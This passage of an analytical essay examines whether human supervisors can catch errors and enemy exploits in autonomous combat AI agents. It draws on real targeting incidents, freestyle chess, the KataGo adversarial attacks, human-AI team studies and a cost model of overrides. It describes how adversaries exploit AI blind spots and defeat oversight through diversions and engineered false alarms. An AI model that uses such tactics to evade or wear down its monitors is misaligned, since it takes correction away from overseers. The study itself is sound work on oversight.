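The analyst was the first person who could have caught the error, and missed it. The second use of AI made the error harder for everyone else to catch, because the result looked like the reports that officers normally rely on. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that careless analysts are nothing new, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. None of these accounts suggests that China or anyone else had deceived the chatbot.

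According to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, as summarised by Keating, Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets proposed by Lavender, a system for identifying suspected members of Hamas. They approved these targets despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to approve a strike were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

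The case's implications for supervisors depend on which account is right. If operators had too little time to check targets, a slower process might have caught more errors. If commanders knowingly accepted the error rate, more attentive operators would have made little difference, because the policy was to approve doubtful targets. On either account, the system made the errors on its own, and there are no reports that Hamas tried to exploit it.

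In the same article, Keating describes the US strike on an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Outdated data was the likely cause, and there is no sign of enemy deception. Military Times reported that it was still unclear whether a person had verified the target. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. At that rate, few targets are likely to get a fresh look from someone willing to doubt them, even though many people share the work of checking targets and can do part of it beforehand.

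### People who caught the error

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to treat a missile warning as a false alarm is the usual answer to cases like these. Scharre's book *Army of None* describes how tense the moment was. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Moscow feared retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September, the Oko satellite warning system reported an American launch. Petrov doubted the report because it showed only a few missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack.

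Petrov could catch Oko's error without being better than it at detecting missiles, because he knew what a nuclear attack would look like and the one Oko reported looked wrong. That knowledge protects well against faults, which often produce implausible results, but less well against an enemy, who can choose something plausible. Anyone who wanted to fool Petrov would have shown him hundreds of missiles. His case also became famous because he was right, so we can't tell from it how many officers in his position would have done the same.

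The Chinese ship is in some ways a better example for supporters of oversight, because the people who stopped the operation had no reputation for genius and no unusual warning system to doubt. Armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials decided to look at the report more closely. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) likewise reports that they called off the operation after finding the chatbot's error. Despite the analyst's failure, other people still had a chance to check the source. They had time because a boarding takes a while to prepare, and a reason to check because it could have started a war. A supervisor has neither the time nor a reason to check an agent's hundredth routine manoeuvre of the day.

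People can also reject a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, replaced its identification with their own.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, former Ranger platoon leader Ramos (2026) argues that AI cannot replace people in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and social cues to work out what people intend, whereas a computer compares what it detects with patterns it has learned.

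Ramos wants the machine to inform the decision and the person to make it, but his own experience supports the first part at least as well as the second. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in a certain place. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He grants that software that compared the sources and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in orderly settings such as controlled airspace, where both Patriot accidents happened.

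### Training, workload and displays

People who have seen a machine fail check it more. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 volunteers run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some saw the computer make mistakes during training, while others were only told that it could. The first group checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

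An army could apply this by showing supervisors the agent they oversee being exploited, and by inserting simulated exploits into normal shifts, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Supervisors would then see exploits more often, and Wolfe's results suggest that rarity is a large part of the problem. The approach works only for exploits the army already knows about or can invent, though close variants may be just as easy to spot, as they were in Go.

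Reducing the workload should help too. Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers did well when they had only the gauges to watch, which supports giving one person the sole job of looking for signs that an agent is being exploited. That person would still go long stretches with nothing happening and would need to be relieved often. Armies that buy autonomous weapons to save personnel may not want to staff this role.

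Displays should aim to make the supervisor think before he agrees. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people check the machine's output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. A display could, for example, ask the supervisor where he would send the drones before showing him the agent's plan. This would recreate the cadets' advantage, but only in operations slow enough to allow it. Displaying the agent's confidence is easier and would help with many ordinary errors, but not with a blind spot like KataGo's.

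Keating reports that after the Minab strike, Palantir changed its Maven targeting system so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Such a check might have caught outdated data. It reduces people's workload somewhat, but it also gives them another reason to assume that someone or something has already checked the intelligence.

### An enemy who targets the supervisor

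An intelligent enemy will try to exploit the supervisor's weaknesses as well as the agent's, most simply by keeping the supervisor busy. If people overlook faults when they have other work, an attacker can start a noisy diversion elsewhere and use the exploit while the supervisor deals with the diversion. The signs of the exploit can be visible on a camera or screen, as long as they seem less urgent than everything else shown there.

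An enemy can also undermine oversight more slowly, by causing false alarms. In an invented example, a warning system detects 90% of exploits, gives a false alarm in 2% of ordinary engagements, and faces an exploit once in a thousand engagements. In 10,000 engagements it will sound about 209 alarms, of which nine, or one in 23, will be real. If the enemy learns which harmless manoeuvres set it off and raises the false alarm rate to 12%, only about one alarm in 134 will be real. The system will still detect 90% of exploits, but few supervisors would take its alarms seriously.

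Repeated false alarms have misled armies even without AI. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly gathered troops near the Suez Canal for exercises. Israel mobilised in the spring, at considerable cost, and no attack came. When Egyptian forces massed again in October, Israeli intelligence believed until almost the last moment that they were there for another exercise.

An enemy can also exploit a supervisor who takes every alarm seriously. The enemy can make a healthy agent look compromised, for example by sending decoys that draw it into odd but harmless manoeuvres, and hope that the supervisor grounds it just before the real attack. A supervisor who expects this trick may leave the agent running when it really is compromised.

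Someone outside the engagement is better placed to deal with both tricks. An analyst who collects alarms from many units can investigate what set them off, and a sudden rise in false alarms may be the first sign that an enemy is probing the system. This analysis takes days rather than seconds, so the operator at the console still has to decide what to do about the next alarm without it.

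## Do people improve the decisions of a machine stronger than they are?

A supervisor who notices something odd in time still has to make a better decision than the agent would, which is hard if the agent is better at the task. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from chess and laboratory tasks such as sorting pictures, so it applies to weapons only by analogy.

### Augmentation and synergy

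A mixed team can do well in two different senses, which Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) define in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of recent chess research. Let P(H) be how well the human performs alone, P(A) how well the machine performs alone, and P(H + A) how well they perform together. Then

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}.

A team of a person and a machine has positive augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and positive synergy if it also does better than the machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which augmentation was positive but synergy was negative. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews on their own were right 55% of the time, and an AI was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answers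 before deciding were right 69% of the time, which was 14 percentage points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

If the law requires a person to approve every strike, an army cannot use the agent alone, so it can reasonably ask about augmentation. If the army is free to choose whether to involve a person, it should ask about synergy. Chess researchers have rarely measured synergy, even though it is easy to measure in chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted the chess research published since 2023 into 84 groups of studies, and only seven of those groups evaluated synergy.

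A person working with a much stronger machine may mostly add errors, because they have few chances to improve its choices and many chances to spoil them. Such a person has been called an "asymmetric error channel".

Suppose an agent makes the right decision 98% of the time and its supervisor 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions, the supervisor will be right and the agent wrong about 16 times, and the agent will be right and the supervisor wrong about 196 times. A supervisor who overrode the agent whenever they disagreed would do harm about twelve times as often as good. If he overrode it only in the 16 cases where he is right and the agent is wrong, the team would be almost perfect, but he feels equally sure of himself in many of the 196 cases where he is wrong.

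### Freestyle chess

Scharre used chess teams of humans and computers as a model for combining people and weapons, and those teams are still the best-known example used to argue that people can improve a stronger machine's decisions. Garry Kasparov introduced what he called advanced chess in 1998, a year after he lost to the computer Deep Blue. Each player consulted a chess program, or engine, during the game. The engine was meant to calculate tactics while the human supplied strategy.

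Freestyle chess allowed any combination of people and computers. A sponsor in Abu Dhabi paid for eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 on Playchess, an online server. Two Hydra machines, supercomputers built for chess, entered the first tournament, and both went out before the quarter-finals (ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). When four teams were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

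Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398), won the Freestyle Chess Tournament, although some of the grandmasters they faced were rated about 1,000 points higher. They used three ordinary computers and four commercial engines, and beat a grandmaster's team 2.5–1.5 in the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

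In a New York Review of Books essay excerpted in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), Kasparov thought the amateurs had won because they were good at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions. Weak players with a good method had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players who worked less well with their computers.

The later tournaments fit this lesson less well. A team driven by Hydra won the second (ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, 2006). In the sixth, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control played without human help and finished first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage (ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). The programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master, won the final, where Mission Control came only sixth (Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle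 Tournament*, 2007). Still, in *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) write that teams of humans and engines consistently took first place in these tournaments, although the engines were already stronger than any human.

Winning a tournament doesn't prove synergy, however, because the teams differed in their hardware and in how many engines they ran. A team with four engines might beat a single engine even if the person contributed little. A proper test would have the same computers play with and without the person.

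The computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan came closer to such a test in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* by comparing the quality of the moves. He took 850 performances from freestyle tournaments, each at least 100 moves long, and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. He used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to examine every position. An earlier version of his study used the engine Rybka, which could have favoured the many freestyle teams that relied on it.

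When Regan ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, freestyle teams took eight of the top ten places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They would have taken about half if they had been no better than computers alone. But when he ranked the performances by average error, which is how much worse the moves were on average than the best ones by Stockfish's evaluation, freestyle teams took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

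Both results could be true if the teams found the best move more often but made bigger mistakes when they missed it. Regan's rankings don't establish this, because different teams may have done well on each measure. That pattern would matter for weapons, where one large mistake can outweigh many small improvements. Most of the computers that beat the teams on average error came from a series of engine matches with longer time limits, which may also explain their advantage.

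### Less and less to add

By 2013, people who followed freestyle chess were wondering whether humans still helped. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*, the economist Tyler Cowen listed four ways a person could help an engine: steering its search away from unpromising lines, asking for a closer look where several engines disagreed, managing the clock, and preparing a trap based on the opposing engine's known openings.

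People need time to improve a machine's decisions. In a chess forum discussion that Cowen reported, most people thought that humans still helped when they had a day for each move. Some thought humans had stopped helping in ninety-minute games, and Cowen thought they had long been useless in games of a minute or less. These were experienced players' opinions, and nobody in the discussion had measured the effect. If humans had stopped helping in ninety-minute games, the freestyle teams that Scharre held up as a model in 2016 were already out of date at the speed they had played. Those teams still had one to two minutes per move in a 60-move game, whereas USS Carney's crew had only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile.

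Correspondence chess players may take days over a move and use any engine they like. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to beat opponents who had engines. In one game, a well-known book and the engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

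Edwards thinks engines based on neural networks have removed most such opportunities. In the championship he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn. He then realised that the next step of his plan would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he won only two games in the tournament. One opponent entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the remaining 120 games ended in an ordinary win.

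The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins were awarded because a former champion had died during the tournament, and ten players shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). A year later, 54% of the games in the following final had finished, all of them as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Around 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments now end in draws, and organisers have started testing a scoring system that distinguishes better draws from worse ones (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*).

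These draws don't prove that people add nothing. Both sides have a person and an engine, so two people who each contributed a lot could still draw, and the federation doesn't enter engines on their own for comparison. But if an engine alone can avoid losing to anyone, even a human partner with good ideas can't improve its results against opponents who use one.

### Choosing between a human move and a machine move

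Shoresh and Loewenstein used computer simulations of mixed teams to make the comparison that the freestyle tournaments lacked. A person in a mixed team thinks of moves and also chooses whether to play his own move or the machine's. Making that choice is close to a supervisor's job, and the simulations isolate it.

Maia, a network that learned only from human games and plays like a strong club player, took the human's part. Its partner was Leela, a network that learned only by playing against itself. Neither searched ahead. The two played as a team against Stockfish. When both chose the same move, the team played it. Otherwise a third program, the selector, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games, two from each of 500 opening positions. The score is the average result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

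Shoresh and Loewenstein first used a version of Leela that was about as strong as Maia.

| Team or player | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Both, with an expert selector at its weakest | 0.48 |
| Both, with an expert selector at its best | 0.50 |
| Both, with a trained selector | 0.54 |
| Both, with an approximate oracle | 0.80 |

A team that chose at random scored somewhere between Maia and Leela, so merely mixing the two partners' moves did not help.

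The expert selector was a stronger version of Stockfish, which evaluated the two proposed moves and picked the one it rated higher. With its deepest search, it would have scored 0.94 playing alone. But when it could only choose between Maia's move and Leela's, the team never scored above 0.50, and making the expert stronger barely helped. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because the expert judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It could therefore choose a move that was excellent only with precise follow-up, which neither partner would find.

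A supervisor who steps in briefly and then hands control back could make the same mistake. If he orders a daring flanking movement that the agent does not know how to complete, he may leave it worse off than if he had done nothing. He needs to know what the agent will do next, as well as what a good commander would do.

The trained selector started with no chess knowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained it on disagreements between Maia and Leela. For each one, they played out the game from both proposed moves and recorded which turned out better. In its test games the selector was given only the position, not the two moves, so it had to learn which kinds of position suited which partner. It did better than the expert, which suggests that knowing the partners' strengths can matter more than being good at chess. The selector did pick up some chess, though. For example, it paid more attention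 to pieces under attack, even though nobody had taught it how the pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a human selector with no knowledge of the game would probably fail.

It was hard to describe what the selector had learned. Familiar features of a position, such as the number of pieces or the safety of the king, had only small effects on its choices. When Shoresh and Loewenstein trained a simpler selector that could only add such features together, it chose the same partner every time. A large network that combined the features in complicated ways produced synergy, with a score of 0.47. If the strengths of a person and a combat agent depend on similarly complicated combinations of features in ordinary operations, the supervisor will not be able to use a short checklist to decide when to take over.

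The oracle estimates how much a perfect selector could gain. For each disagreement, it played out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent, with the stronger partner making the team's later moves, and chose the move that led to the better result. No real player could do this, because it requires knowing how the opponent will reply. The oracle is only an approximation, so a true oracle could have scored higher than 0.80.

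The researchers then made the partners unequal by replacing Leela with three successively stronger versions and strengthening the opponent to match, while Maia stayed the same. With the first of these versions, the expert selector and the trained selector both still did better than Leela alone, but with the two strongest, only the oracle did, by a considerable amount.

The oracle rarely chose the weaker partner's move, perhaps partly because it was designed to assume that the stronger partner would play the rest of the game. But it also scored very well, so Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker partner can contribute a few very valuable decisions, which are hard to find because they are so rare.

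For the supervisor of a strong agent, this means that useful overrides probably exist but are few and hard to recognise. The size of the oracle's gain is less informative, because the oracle could see the future. The simulations probably also understate the gap between a person and a modern engine, since even the strongest Leela played without search. But Maia could only offer a move, not discuss it. Real freestyle players asked their engines questions and compared several engines, which may explain how they succeeded with engines much stronger than themselves.

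### Mixed teams in Go

There is much less evidence from Go. In May 2017, AlphaGo took part in two exhibition games in Wuzhen, China. In one, the professionals Gu Li and Lian Xiao played against each other, each alternating moves with AlphaGo as his partner. Lian's pair won. In the other, five professionals who could consult each other played against AlphaGo and lost.

Neither game tested whether a person and AlphaGo together play better than AlphaGo alone. In the pairs game, both sides combined a professional with AlphaGo, so neither side showed how AlphaGo would have done by itself. The format also differed from supervision, because each professional had to choose half of his side's moves even when he had nothing to add. The five professionals who played as a team had no machine to help them, so their defeat shows only that a team of strong players was weaker than AlphaGo.

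The attacks on KataGo provide better evidence, although the people in those studies did not supervise it. The "omniscient observer" that Tseng and colleagues use to define robustness is much like the chess oracle. In both cases, someone who knew exactly when to hand a decision to the weaker player could greatly improve the stronger player's results. Shoresh and Loewenstein found no simple rule that describes the weaker player's useful decisions in ordinary chess, but a beginner could learn one for the cyclic attack in a short lesson.

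### Laboratory experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged widely, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a supervisor in the loop would.

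They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
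| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better partner alone. For creative tasks, the result was too uncertain to rule out no difference between the team and the better partner, though it was clearly better than the result for choosing between fixed options. Most overrides are closer to choosing between fixed options, since the supervisor accepts or rejects what the agent proposes.

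The split by whether people or the AI did better alone matters most for this dispute. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest it arises because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Cabrera and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Their AI was equally accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds, and the two tasks had the same layout. But people were better than the AI at identifying birds. They got 81% right alone, compared with the AI's 73%, and 90% when they worked with it. People who could tell the birds apart could presumably also tell when the AI had got one wrong.

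The results varied widely between experiments, so −0.54 is not a forecast for any particular weapon. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues think people and AI might do better if each handled the part of the job it does best, instead of both making the whole decision. Only three of the experiments tried this, and the average result was positive but very uncertain.

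People in these experiments also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments. The typical study gave each person 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions that told people the right answers. Synergy averaged +0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the others, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Explanations seemed to help when people also learned the right answers (+0.30) and to hurt when they didn't (−0.31).

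No study varied the feedback on purpose, so some other feature of the experiments may explain the difference. If feedback does help, a supervisor who has worked with an agent for months should do better than a volunteer who has seen it for half an hour. But Berger and colleagues point out that late or unclear feedback makes learning harder, and feedback in war is often both late and unclear. For example, a supervisor may never find out whether the vehicle his agent destroyed was the right one.

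Even good feedback from ordinary operations could teach a human overseer the wrong lesson about exploits. If the agent is right in almost every case he checks, he learns not to intervene, which is correct until an enemy starts choosing cases where the agent is wrong. Simulated exploits during normal shifts would give him feedback on those cases too.

### When the opponent aims at a flaw

Sceptics can fairly cite these results against a supervisor who constantly second-guesses a strong agent, but the results are much weaker evidence about a supervisor who is there to catch exploits. Regan measured the quality of moves in tournament games, and the team in Shoresh and Loewenstein's study played an ordinary engine that had not been trained to beat it. Neither study shows what happens when an opponent keeps steering the machine into positions it misjudges.

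Ordinary results can hide how much a person could improve a strong engine's decisions. In correspondence chess, engines almost never lose, so a human partner appears to have nothing to add. KataGo's record against people looked just as hard to improve until the cyclic attack appeared. An amateur could then have saved nearly every game against that attack by making the right move at the right moment.

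A person may be stronger than the machine inside its blind spot. The cyclic adversary nearly always beat KataGo but lost to a novice. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite this as a case where players can't be ranked in a single order of skill, because KataGo beats people, people beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo. They also mention chess problems that superhuman engines fail but people can solve by reasoning. Human supervision against this kind of opponent is therefore like the experiments in which people working alone outperformed the AI, where Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining the two improved results.

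Suppose the invented agent from earlier makes the right decision only 5% of the time in its blind spot, while the supervisor is still right 80% of the time. In 1,000 such decisions, the supervisor will be right and the agent wrong about 760 times, and the reverse will happen about ten times. Overriding the agent at every disagreement is therefore an excellent policy in the blind spot, although it was a terrible one in ordinary operations.

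This argument needs two qualifications. First, the person isn't always stronger than the agent in its blind spot. A novice can see that a ring of stones is in danger, but an exploit that lures a swarm of drones out of position might also fool the officer supervising them. Second, in the experiments where teams did well, people were better than the AI across the whole task, so they were usually right to rely on their own judgement. The supervisor of a strong agent is better than it only in a few situations, which he may not recognise. He has learned from experience to trust the agent, and inside the blind spot that trust is misplaced. He should therefore expect less than the +0.46 from the experiments unless he has some way to know which situation he is in.

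A supervisor might improve a stronger agent's decisions by running a second agent, trained differently, and looking closely wherever the two disagree. Cowen considered this kind of comparison the most durable way for people to help an engine. But a second agent is useful only if its blind spots are different, and two agents that learned by similar methods may share them. The adversary that beat KataGo at Go rarely beat other programs, such as Leela Zero, but people who copied its method did. The programs therefore had much the same flaw, and the adversary had not learned how to lead the others into it. If Leela Zero had been checking KataGo's moves, both might have rated the doomed ring of stones as safe.

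A program could also take over the job of choosing between agents. Cowen noted in 2024, in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, that software now decided which engine to trust, which had been the human's main contribution. His example was a system by Tom Zahavy and colleagues that combined up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero using different strategies. It did better than AlphaZero alone, both in games and on puzzles that confuse conventional engines. Such a system works at machine speed, which a human can't. Its results in ordinary games and puzzles don't show whether it would withstand an adversary trained against the whole group.

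Some of what people contributed in freestyle and correspondence chess was closer to attack than to supervision. They studied the opposing engine's openings, prepared traps at home and looked for plans too long for it to foresee. Edwards prepared one of his best ideas well before the game where he used it. People were good at this because they could choose the position and take as long as they liked. An enemy looking for exploits in a combat agent has the same advantages, while the supervisor has to respond to a situation the enemy chose, in whatever time is left.

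A combat agent may be stronger than its supervisor at some tasks and weaker at others. Chess engines and KataGo are far better than any human at the whole game, but a machine that flies a fighter superbly may still be worse than an infantry officer at judging whether a crouching child is a threat. For tasks the person does better, the laboratory results favour giving them the final decision if they have time to make it, even when no enemy is exploiting the machine.

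## When does adding a supervisor reduce losses?

A supervisor can be worse than the agent at most decisions and still be worth having, if he rescues it from its blind spots often enough. A simple model shows how often that is. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let

- *q* be the share of engagements in which an enemy exploits the agent,
- *L* the loss from an exploit that nobody corrects,
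- *d* the share of exploits that the supervisor corrects in time,
- *f* the share of ordinary engagements in which he wrongly overrides the agent,
- *c* the cost of each wrongful override, and
- *s* the cost of the delay he adds to every engagement.

Supervision reduces losses if

*q* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *c* + *s*.

The left side is the average loss the supervisor prevents per engagement, and the right side is the average loss he causes. Suppose an uncorrected exploit causes a loss of 100 units and a wrongful override causes a loss of 10. The supervisor wrongly overrides the agent in 5% of ordinary engagements, and the delay causes a loss of 0.3 units each time.

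| Situation | *q* | *d* | Loss prevented | Loss caused | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few exploits, half corrected | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.79 | +0.21 |
| Few exploits, fewer corrected | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Many exploits | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15.00 | 0.55 | +14.45 |
| Many exploits, none corrected | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 |

If the enemy exploits the agent in 2% of engagements, the supervisor has to correct about 40% of the exploits to reduce losses. If the enemy does so in 50% of engagements, correcting just over 1% is enough. But if the supervisor corrects none of them (*d* = 0), supervision only adds to losses, however often the enemy attacks. A ship's crew with a few seconds to understand an unfamiliar exploit may correct almost none.

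### Most overrides will be wrong

In the first row of the table, exploits occur in 200 of 10,000 engagements, and the supervisor corrects 100 of them. He also wrongly overrides the agent in 490 of the 9,800 ordinary engagements. Although he is ten times as likely to override during an exploit as at other times, only 100 of his 590 overrides, or about 17%, are correct.

This is the base-rate problem. When exploits are rare, a few errors among the many ordinary engagements outnumber the correct overrides, just as false alarms outnumbered real ones in the earlier warning system example. Intrusion detection on computer networks has the same problem because nearly all network activity is harmless. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000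 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

In this example, the commander should keep the supervisor even though five out of six overrides are mistakes, because a correct override prevents a loss of 100 units and a wrongful one causes a loss of only 10. The supervisor should therefore override whenever he thinks the chance of an exploit is above one in eleven. If he waits until an exploit is more likely than not, he will let through exploits that were worth stopping.

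Making the supervisor more cautious can increase the share of his overrides that are correct but reduce losses by less overall. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise. Suppose the combat agent's supervisor waits for a second sign before acting, and the two signs are independent and equally reliable. He then corrects 25% of exploits and wrongly overrides the agent in 0.25% of ordinary engagements. About 67% of his overrides are now correct, but the net gain falls from 0.21 to about 0.18. In a real engagement, waiting would also use up part of the intervention window.

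The formula leaves out how being wrong so often affects the supervisor. Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a detector well before half its alarms were false, though he relied on studies of industrial plants because nobody had tested this in computer security. Pilots seem similar. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), their trust in Auto GCAS, which takes over an aircraft to stop it hitting the ground, depended on keeping false alarms very rare. A supervisor may likewise stop overriding the agent if his overrides usually turn out to be mistakes, and *d* would then fall towards zero. Telling him beforehand that a good supervisor is wrong five times out of six might help him persist.

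A better option is to raise *d* without raising *f*, for instance by adding an automatic alarm. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a formula for the best performance a person and an alarm can achieve together. By that formula, an alarm as good as the supervisor in the first row could raise the share of exploits he recognises from 50% to about 69% without increasing wrongful overrides. The net gain would nearly triple if he could also correct all of those exploits in time. This assumes that he gives the alarm exactly the right weight and that its errors are unrelated to his. The alarm must also work independently of the agent, since KataGo's own estimate of its chances stayed high in the games it was about to lose.

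Meyer and Kuchar also find that a person adds little to an alarm that is much better than they are. Someone half as sensitive as the alarm improves their combined performance by about 3% at best, and if the person trusts the alarm too little, the two together do worse than the alarm alone.

### Paying before anyone attacks

Before an enemy has found an exploit, *q* is zero. The supervisor then adds 0.8 units of loss per engagement and prevents none, and all his overrides are wrong. Like insurance, supervision looks wasteful until it is needed.

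With these numbers, supervising the agent for 1,000 engagements in which the enemy uses no exploit adds 800 units of losses. If the enemy then learns an exploit and uses it half the time, even the weaker supervisor, who corrects only 30% of exploits, saves 14.45 units per engagement and makes up for the 800 after 56 engagements. If the army would have noticed the losses and grounded the agent after 20 engagements anyway, the supervisor saves only 289 units. Supervision is therefore most useful where an exploit would otherwise go unnoticed for a long time, as it might if the enemy used it sparingly.

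An insurer also owes a fixed sum, but nobody can guarantee that a supervisor will perform when needed. After years without an exploit, the supervisor may be out of practice, so an army could pay for supervision all that time and get very little protection when an attack comes.

Like the quiet period, exercises without a serious adversary can show how much the supervisor slows the agent down and how often he interrupts it needlessly, but not how many exploits he would correct, because there aren't any. An army that judged supervision by the results of such exercises would see only its drawbacks. An exercise in which attackers used an exploit in every engagement would exaggerate how often the supervisor is needed. It would be more useful to measure *d*, *f* and *s* separately, and then calculate how large *q* would have to be for supervision to reduce losses. With the numbers in the first row,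 *q* would have to be above about 1.6%.

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an enemy's countermeasures can spoil a weapon, though the weapon was a guided shell with no learned policy. Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute telling Congress that the GPS-guided Excalibur shell's hit rate fell from 70% when Ukraine first used it to 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. If jamming explains the whole fall, the share of shells it spoiled rose from zero to about 91%.

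Other accounts agree on how far the hit rate fell but not on how quickly. A Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, based on confidential Ukrainian assessments, says the rate fell below 10% over months, after which Ukraine stopped using the shells. The Kyiv Post adds that it was unclear whether other factors contributed.

A supervisor should become much readier to override as exploits become more common. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out signals from noise, separates how well someone can tell the two apart from how readily he reports a signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people who oversee AI. In the version that Meyer and Kuchar use, the best threshold for acting is

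((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (*c* / *L*).

When *q* is 2%, the supervisor should override only if what he sees is at least 4.9 times as likely during an exploit as during an ordinary engagement. When *q* is 50%, the threshold falls to 0.1, so he should override even if what he sees is several times as likely during an ordinary engagement as during an exploit.

Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments, some on military target detection, in which people changed their decision thresholds too little when the odds or the consequences of errors changed. A supervisor used to quiet engagements would therefore probably be too slow to override when an enemy began to use an exploit, even if he knew that attacks had become common.

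When attacks are common enough, it is better to treat every case as an attack than to wait for signs of one. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked this out for computer networks with a model much like the one here. They assumed that the loss from missing an intrusion is 500 times the loss from responding to a false alarm. With the detector they examined, an administrator should then ignore all alarms if fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion, and treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.7% are.

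The supervisor in the first row has similar limits. If he misses only exploits that show him no sign, and an override always works, he should ignore his suspicions when *q* is below about 1% and override every time when it is above about 16%. In practice, overriding every time means grounding the agent. To apply such a rule, an army would need a running estimate of *q* built from records of many engagements.

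### One policy, many weapons

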